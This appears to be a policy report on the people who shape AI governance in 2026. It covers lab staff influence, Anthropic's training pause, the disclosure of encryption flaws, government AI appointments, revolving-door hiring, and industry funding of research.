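The team's strategy is to persuade large states to pass similar laws, which would work as a national standard without Congress. Axios credits OpenAI with influencing the AI transparency laws of California and New York, but doesn't say what the company changed in either.

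Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that the ordinary technical staff who build and test models have more power than their job titles suggest because they are hard to replace. One technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Even fairly new hires can affect which features a lab builds first and how it tests them. But the author concedes that probably no single employee can stop a release.

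Researchers have this power because their skills are scarce, so it may not last. If labs automate AI research, executives will worry much less about researchers threatening to quit.

### Anthropic delays a training run

Amodei argued publicly for a slowdown before Anthropic delayed anything. In July 2026, he and several of his co-founders signed an open letter about pacing AI development. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and monitoring, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

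On November 24 an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned that the company had delayed pretraining a model so that it could improve security. Amodei gave the details six days later, and the company said the delay could run past January if it was not satisfied with its progress. More than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, were moving from model-building to safety work. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

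In the passage that StanislavKrym posted, Amodei did not say who made the decision. He wrote that "we recently decided" on a higher standard, and did not mention a board vote, advice from the trust or a request from staff. He called the company's steps unilateral, which suggests that no government or rival had a formal part in them. Anthropic could presumably also reverse them on its own.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

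Outsiders can do little to check how much the company gave up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a trick, someone inside would blow the whistle. That is plausible, but only if employees who knew about it felt free to say so.

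### Two labs find flaws in encryption

Researchers set off the other decision by testing what unreleased models could do. At Anthropic and OpenAI they separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) described "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, give a timeline of the week in which the public found out:

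- **November 30:** Anthropic announced a different result, a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical.
- **December 2:** The National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
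- **December 5:** After days of falling cryptocurrency prices, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their findings. The White House circulated their statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

The officials' messages were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that the NSA, in its own notice on December 2, had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

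So a few researchers made the discovery, and their companies and US officials decided what to tell everyone else. The companies mention consulting the US government and nobody else. They named no affected algorithm, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. This secrecy is easy to defend, since a published method would help attackers before defenders had finished upgrading, but it left most cryptographers, banks and foreign governments responding to a warning they could not check. Independent experts had been able to judge how much Anthropic's other result mattered because they could examine it.

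The two labs had planned to finish moving their own systems to the newer encryption several years from now, but because of the findings they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

### How staff put pressure on their employers

Employees at American labs generally have no formal vote on these decisions. The Brookings commentary suggests they could demand a board seat or a works council, an elected staff body that management has to consult. For now they rely on argument, publicity and the threat of leaving.

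The largest public effort so far is the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 by the end of the month. In September, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, put the number at more than 1,300. The essay describes the signatories as calling on Washington to back an international slowdown, and ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) also describes the letter as a request to slow development.

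The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the world to have the option of buying time, so someone who thought the current speed was fine could have signed.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management either. It argued that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, which executives can accept without admitting that they have done anything wrong. This probably made it safer for junior staff to sign, and it makes the number of signatures a poor measure of dissent.

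Besides OpenAI's pause in training, two other things the signatories might have wanted happened after the letter. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small part of the international arrangements the signatories had asked for. The letter may have helped with all three, but a summer of security incidents would have pushed executives and officials the same way.

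Private dissent seems to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. Mills gives no figure for "many", and people who talk to a reporter are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

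OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and pointed to its pretraining delay. Anthropic had already decided on that delay, so the article can't have caused it, but the arguments among staff that Mills described may have contributed.

Some employees resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic over safety concerns. He spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Eleven days later, Amodei made a much milder proposal, that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Nolan presents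 the proposal as a response to critics, who by then also included a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, so Coxon's influence on it can't be isolated.

Resignations can have larger effects when people leave together. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and some of those who left to start new labs said they wanted to build AI around different values. The founders' departure gave other researchers another choice of employer and added a rival to OpenAI in the race to develop AI.

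Whistleblowers take evidence to a regulator or the press, usually at greater personal risk. In 2024 some of them asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, which they said discouraged staff from reporting problems to the authorities. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids large AI developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Other employees who reported the same danger would have to rely on more general employment law.

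### Who gets hired, and what ties them to the company

The technical jobs may require a doctorate-level background and experience with very large clusters of chips, which few people can get outside a lab. Standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more by early 2025, according to Brookings, far more than a government agency or university can pay. Policy jobs depend more on contacts and political experience, as OpenAI's three state hires show.

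Location further limits who can get these jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. A foreigner who wants to work in the United States usually needs an employer to sponsor a visa. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a fee of 100,000 dollars, initially for a year, on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. A frontier lab can easily afford the fee, but a small nonprofit that wants to scrutinise the lab may not be able to.

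Dissent can also be riskier for employees on visas than for their American colleagues. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, so a worker who quarrels with a manager may risk having to move a family abroad as well as losing a salary.

Labs look for fit as well as ability. Personal referrals probably strengthen this preference, since people tend to recommend those they already know, but the labs publish too little about their applicants for outsiders to measure the effect. In *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Fore reported that Anthropic was asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Amodei was reportedly worried that AI workers cared more about money than about the mission. The question may screen out some people who only want to get rich, though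 a candidate who wants the job can guess the right answer.

Shares give employees a direct interest in the company's success. Anthropic raised a record 81.3 billion dollars when it went public, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the sale created billionaires and multimillionaires among the company's staff. The 7 percent rise in the share price on the morning of Amodei's announcement was worth about 350,000 dollars on paper to an employee with 5 million dollars in shares.

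Wealth can also make people more independent. An engineer who can sell enough shares to retire has less to fear from being fired than one with a mortgage and no savings. Shares that an employee receives only after several more years at the company have the opposite effect, because anyone who resigns on principle gives them up.

Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised after the report, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Staff had worked under these terms for years before the public heard of them, so former employees' earlier silence was weak evidence that they had no complaints.

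### Do people who care about safety gain more influence inside?

The case for joining a lab is mostly about timing and knowledge. The researchers who found the encryption flaws knew about them well before almost anyone else, and people who work on a model can see which safeguards would help and which would backfire. They can also act much faster than a legislature. Amodei makes a similar case for Anthropic as a whole. He thinks a careful lab at the frontier can publish safety methods for others to copy and put pressure on rivals to match its practices, making the total risk lower than it would be without Anthropic.

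Taking a job gives a person influence only to the extent that they act differently from the next candidate. If both would have run the same tests and raised the same objections, the hire changes very little. The Brookings piece acknowledges that when people resign because they can't change a company's direction, others take their place, "often with similar ideas". Being easy to replace weakens the case for joining a lab and also for quitting one in protest.

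Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the argument about the whole company. He argues that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If its best practices are still far from good enough, as he believes, the improvement in safety doesn't make up for the faster race. He also questions Amodei's habit of asking recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Candidates know they have to show cultural fit, so they may praise a practice that had little to do with their choice.

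The same filter may explain why insiders agree with their employers. Someone who thinks nobody should build frontier AI is unlikely to apply, and an interviewer looking for fit may reject those who do. People may also come to agree after they join, because their friends work there, their savings depend on the share price, and they would find it unpleasant to believe their work is dangerous.

The complaints Mills heard are evidence against the strongest version of this reply. Some people inside the labs want training to stop, which puts them in sharp disagreement with their employers, and others have left. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Some of the researchers who broke with the company say it pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

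To find out how much a lab changes its employees' minds, researchers would have to question applicants before they were hired and again some years later. They would also need to follow people who failed the interview or turned down an offer. Resignations and open letters can't replace such a study, because they leave out everyone who stayed quiet.

Safety-minded people who join a lab probably gain influence over questions the lab treats as open, such as how to test a model or protect it from theft. They seem to gain much less influence over whether the lab should build the model at all. Most people who would say no never join, and employees who come to that view tend to leave.

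Embedding evaluators in a lab, with access like an employee's, can give outsiders some of an insider's knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit such evaluators, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. Landemore and Tang object that the labs hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. An evaluator who owns no shares in a lab may still depend on it for future contracts.

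## Who is appointed to oversee AI, and where officials go next

Taxpayers, not labs, pay government evaluators, but the evaluators depend on the officials who appointed them, and some will want to work at a lab later. Personnel records and news reports show who gets these posts and where they go afterwards, but rarely give the reasons.

### How people get government posts

An American president fills about 4,000 jobs with political appointees and can dismiss nearly all of them at will. More than 1,000 of these appointees need Senate approval. Arvind Raman, an engineering dean at Purdue University, needed it to become director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as NIST (2026) announced in July. The director of CAISI, the AI testing center within NIST, needs no Senate vote. Under President Biden, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named several of the center's first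 leaders herself, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Most other federal employees are career civil servants. Agencies are supposed to hire them on merit, usually after advertising the job, and need a reason to fire them once they have passed probation. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to weaken this protection for people in policy posts, which the government estimated would affect about 50,000 jobs. A few people in these offices are fellows paid by an outside organisation.

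A president can also put people who already hold other posts in charge of AI policy. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which is to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Three other officials will lead it with him, including Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so its leaders can do only what their other jobs or the president's backing allow.

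### David Sacks and the 130-day limit

Some officials work for the government part-time and keep a private job. The U.S. Code defines a "special government employee" as someone whom an agency takes on, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The category lets agencies bring in people who would not give up their careers for a government salary.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 and remained a partner in his firm, Craft Ventures. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) reported that he would not have to sell his investments or publish a list of them.

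Special employees are still subject to the main federal conflict-of-interest law, which makes it a crime for officials to take a substantial part in a government matter that affects their own finances. Other rules are looser for them than for regular employees, who generally can't represent private clients in dealings with the government. Special employees can do so, except in specific cases they worked on as officials or, once they have served more than 60 days in a year, specific cases before their own department. A private employer may also pay them for the time they spend on government work.

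A waiver can also exempt an appointee from the conflict-of-interest law if the official who appointed them finds that their investments are unlikely to affect the integrity of their work. In March 2025 the White House counsel gave Sacks a waiver for matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*. This let him work on rules for the whole cryptocurrency industry while he held investments in it. He later received another waiver covering AI.

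Sacks sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics, called his waivers a sham and told NPR (2025) that they worked like a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks said on his podcast that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars. That may well be true, but Clark objected to the breadth of the waivers and the investments he still had.

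Outsiders also struggled to check how many days Sacks had worked. A day counts toward the 130-day limit if the person is paid or does more than trivial work. In September 2025, Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress calculated that Sacks would have reached the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office (2025). He left in March 2026 after using up his 130 days, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). If that count is right, he worked about two days a week during his 14 months as the president's chief adviser on AI.

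Sacks kept much of his influence after he left. He became co-chair of the president's science council, whose members include Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* names him among the people who fought over the order that blocked Anthropic's models in June. Trump has since asked the council for a report on the risks of AI, according to ABC News.

### Recruitment in London and Brussels

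Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak picked its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large AI models. Most of the institute's staff are civil servants, and British law requires departments to choose them on merit through fair and open competition, with exceptions for some short-term posts. The institute advertises its jobs and has offered technical staff up to 145,000 pounds a year, which is high for the civil service but low for a frontier lab.

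Former employees of the labs hold senior posts at the institute even though it recruits through open competition. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. When only a few employers offer the relevant experience, even a fair contest will tend to select people who have worked for them.

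The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was already a Commission official. In 2024, three members of the European Parliament questioned how the Commission was choosing the office's leaders. Permanent Commission staff usually have to pass an EU-wide competition, which can take a year or more. To hire technical specialists faster, the office has advertised fixed-term contracts, but these are generally open only to EU citizens. This excludes many of the people who have worked on frontier models, most of whom are in the United States or Britain.

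| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head | Commerce Department, sometimes overruled by the White House | UK government | European Commission |
| How most staff get in | Federal hiring | Advertised civil service posts | EU competitions and advertised contracts |
| Staff | About 30 | About 100 | More than 125 |
| Power over a lab | None; testing is voluntary | None; testing is voluntary | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines |

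The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers of the three. The British institute has had more visible results than CAISI. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models listed several weaknesses the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found.

### What happened at CAISSI

The Biden administration created the center in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in 2026 gave it its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

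In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days the department had replaced him with Chris Fall, and accounts of what happened differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Burns was still going through the process of joining when the department chose Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job.

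The Post's explanation fits the circumstances better, since the department gave no reason for changing its mind. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Burns's career was publicly known when Commerce picked him, so the department may not have cleared the choice with the White House, or may have lost an argument about it.

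Burns seems to have lost his post because the government was quarrelling with his former employer, whereas critics of the revolving door usually worry that officials will favour one. A published rule against hiring anyone who had recently worked at a lab would also have excluded him, but it would have applied to every company, and he would have known about it before he accepted. Other researchers could reasonably conclude that their chances of a government post depend on their employer's relations with the president.

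Fall came from inside government. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, though in April the department had simply called him the next director. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out too. Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

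During the same months, the White House restricted what the center could publish. On May 5 the center announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before their release. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had the announcement deleted a few days later, on the grounds that it would conflict with a planned executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in June officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order. The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities.

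Some of the objections came from the president's own party. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, welcomed the security agencies' involvement but asked the White House to let the center publish its results where possible. He argued that published results helped American researchers and that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

The center still published some research at first. In July it and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment, which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained in August that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under Trump's own AI plan. By November, ABC News said the center had stopped publishing its research. The good reasons for keeping cyberattack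 instructions secret hardly apply to a study of how a chatbot answers questions about Chinese politics.

The White House then moved to supervise the staff more closely. In October, the administration was planning to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a report relayed by Reuters. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

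Congress gives the center only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In 2026 the center has roughly $15 million because it is also drawing on a $10 million government loan spread over two years. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, which would make it harder for a president to sideline.

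Running the center also seems to bring less influence than its name suggests. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department blocked it in June, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, argued for terms industry would prefer. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said Baasch was continuing the work of Sacks and another departed adviser, Sriram Krishnan.

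### Counting the officials who join AI companies

The Revolving Door Project, an American group that campaigns against corporate influence over government, has tried to count moves from government to the AI industry. On August 3, 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior Biden administration officials who had gone to work there. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at more than 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9.

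Several of the people it names seem to be selling AI to the government rather than debating how to regulate it. Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official, leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. OpenAI also hired Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz from the office that awarded federal subsidies for chip factories.

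To build the list, researchers searched for former officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority by job title and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. This is a sound way to find examples, but it can't show how common such moves are. The researchers don't say how many senior officials left the Biden administration in total, or how many went to banks, universities or law firms. If 4,000 senior officials left, 100 would be 2.5 percent. The researchers also don't report what anyone on the list did in office that might have helped a future employer.

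The group defines the AI industry broadly, including chip makers, defence companies, lobbying groups, venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI, and consultancies with clients in the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta account for fewer than half of the people listed. The tracker also covers only one administration, whose officials nearly all had to find new jobs at about the same time, and the group concedes that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some who had hoped to stay. The group publishes the list to persuade the next Democratic president not to rehire the people on it.

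### Three moves

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped oversee Anthropic as a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left when he joined the government in 2024. He still does some government work as a senior technical adviser at CAISSI, but will stay out of all model evaluations and any matters involving OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

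This arrangement deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, since Christiano can't grade OpenAI's models or those of its rivals. But it also prevents a center with about 30 staff from using one of the world's best-known alignment researchers for its main task. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to help OpenAI do better. He sits on the safety committee, which has formal authority to halt a release, and he said he owned no shares in the company. One critic replied that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to act with less integrity. Another reader defended his choice, arguing that some people should give up their public voice for a place inside powerful institutions.

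Dean Ball helped draft Trump's AI plan as a White House adviser in 2025 and joined OpenAI the following summer. He leads a team that works on the company's policy positions and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball had often publicly criticised both the AI industry and the government, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company wanted him to test its thinking.

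Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, praised his experience in technology and governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Liddell is very unlikely to have helped Anthropic while in office, because the company was founded in 2021, the year he left. He joined a few months after Sacks publicly accused one of Anthropic's founders of fearmongering, so the company may also have valued someone whom Republicans knew and trusted.

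Companies hire British officials too. Sunak advises Anthropic, and the investor Matt Clifford joined the company in September after stepping down as chair of a government research agency, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

### Favours, expertise or contacts

The most worrying explanation for why officials move to AI labs is that they did favours for a future employer. This doesn't require a corrupt bargain, since an official only has to avoid making enemies. A more innocent explanation is that few people understand both frontier models and government, so labs and agencies compete to hire them. In that case, ambitious officials have a reason to be strict, because rigorous work shows future employers their ability.

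Researchers have found evidence for both in other fields. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that examiners at the US patent office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. This leniency led the office to issue weaker patents, judging by how often later patents cited them.

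Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite among 336 lawyers who had brought accounting cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator. In their main tests, lawyers who later left for private firms had enforced the law more aggressively than those who stayed, though some groups of lawyers showed signs of leniency. The results may differ because trial lawyers can impress a law firm by beating it in court, while patent examiners who reject applications mostly annoy the applicants.

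Companies may also pay for contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 percent on average. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients must have been paying largely for access to the senator.

The patent study would be hard to repeat for AI. It relied on thousands of similar decisions, each with a named examiner and a public outcome. CAISI has tested a small number of models and now publishes little or nothing about them, so outsiders would have almost no way to notice if one of its evaluators went easy on a future employer.

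### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period limits what officials can do for a set time after they leave office. American law restricts whom former officials may lobby but rarely where they may work. They can never represent an employer before the government in a specific case, such as a contract, that they handled in office. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year, or two years for those at the very top. For special employees like Sacks, the one-year ban applies only if they served at least 60 days in their final year. A Biden order made his appointees promise to extend the one-year ban to two years, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

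None of this would stop a CAISI evaluator from joining a lab the day after leaving and telling its lobbyists how the center works. European rules go somewhat further. Former EU officials must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with their recent work. In Britain, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs said Sunak could join Anthropic in 2025 if he did not lobby the government until two years after he left office. The committee could only advise, and the government has since abolished it and divided its work between two other bodies.

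Longer bans on officials joining AI companies after they leave government would make it harder for companies to reward them with jobs, and their contacts and inside knowledge would have more time to become outdated. But longer bans would also discourage people from entering government. Technical knowledge of AI dates quickly, and a researcher who had to stay away from every lab for two years might never catch up. The people with the best outside offers would be the first to turn down government jobs, so agencies would have to recruit from people the labs don't want.

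Officials respond to these rules, sometimes in ways lawmakers didn't intend. The one-year American ban applies above a certain salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found an unusual number of federal employees earning just below it. In the agencies where the temptation was greatest, about a third of regulators seemed to be holding their pay down, giving up around 5 percent of what they could have earned to stay exempt from the ban. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

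A government could reduce the deterrent by paying people during the ban. Paying a departing evaluator 200,000 dollars to stay out of the industry for a year would cost CAISSI 2 percent of its regular annual budget. Doing so for five people a year would cost 10 percent, not counting pay for their replacements.

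## Who pays for AI policy research and fellowships

An agency that can't match a lab's salaries can still borrow a specialist paid by someone else. Universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, foundations pay for fellows in congressional offices, and officials rely on studies by academics with company grants. Public records show a good deal about who receives this money, but much less about whether it changes anyone's conclusions.

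### What a funder can give

Research grants are the most familiar kind of support. A company or foundation announces a subject, researchers send in proposals, and the funder picks some of them. The winners hire students, publish papers and apply again when the money runs out. A funder can influence a field this way without changing any results, because it chooses which questions are studied, and researchers who know its preferences may never propose anything else. Companies also make unrestricted gifts to university labs, which let professors choose their own subjects but often leave no public record.

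Some researchers work for a university and a company at the same time. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) gives the example of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center whose past or present faculty included a vice president of Google and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Companies supplied about a third of the institute's money. A joint post lets a university keep someone it couldn't otherwise afford and gives the company an early look at students and ideas.

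Companies can also give computing credits, which are vouchers for using their own data centers. A $100,000 credit costs the company much less than that if the chips would otherwise sit idle. A lab that builds its software around one company's cloud may then find it expensive to switch.

Some research is impossible without a company's permission. To study how people use a chatbot, for example, a researcher needs records of their conversations, which only the company has. Strauss, Moure and colleagues write in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that academic partnerships typically come with tight limits on access and require the company's approval before publication.

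An endowed center receives one large gift, invests it and spends the returns. If a $50 million gift earned 4 percent a year, the center could spend $2 million annually. The donor can't easily take the money back, so the center has less reason to worry about displeasing the donor than a lab that will soon need its grant renewed. But the donor may already have defined the center's purpose and had a say in who runs it.

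Outside-paid fellowships bring a funder's money closest to a decision, since the fellow may be drafting the memo or the bill.

### How much AI research has company ties

Abdalla and Abdalla made the best-known early attempt to count professors' financial ties to technology companies. They looked up 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for money from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 whose records were complete enough to judge, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Counting student fellowships and past jobs, including internships, raised the figure to 84 percent. On this broader measure, 32 of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics or fairness and had usable records had ties to the companies.

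Because of missing records, the researchers could not tell whether 118 of the 267 professors had received company grants. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of them had, to 73 percent, if all of them had. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) later cited the study as showing that the "large majority" of computer science faculty had taken company money or jobs. The data support that claim only for professors with usable records at four elite universities.

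Abdalla and Abdalla compared the technology companies to the tobacco industry. By 1986 the tobacco industry's research council had given more than 130 million dollars to independent scientists, who did much sound work with it. But most of the money went to research that had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking, and lawsuits later exposed the industry's motives. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies have similar motives, but argue that the companies' money could distort research even if nobody intended it to.

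In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured companies' share of AI research, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* builds on their work. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Over roughly the same period, the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21 percent to almost 70 percent. By 2021 companies had built 96 percent of the largest models. The three researchers worried that academics would lose the ability to check companies' models or build alternatives, though they did not think universities needed any particular share of AI research.

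Newer studies cover far more papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) identified funders from the acknowledgments of papers at ten top AI conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at where the researchers behind language-processing papers worked. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) sorted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, by type of institution.

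| Study | Papers | What counts as a company tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 | A company among the funders the authors thank | 10% in 2018–2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 | At least one author with a company affiliation | 28% overall, more than a third in 2024 |
| *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* | About 6,500 | A company as the paper's main institution | 22% |

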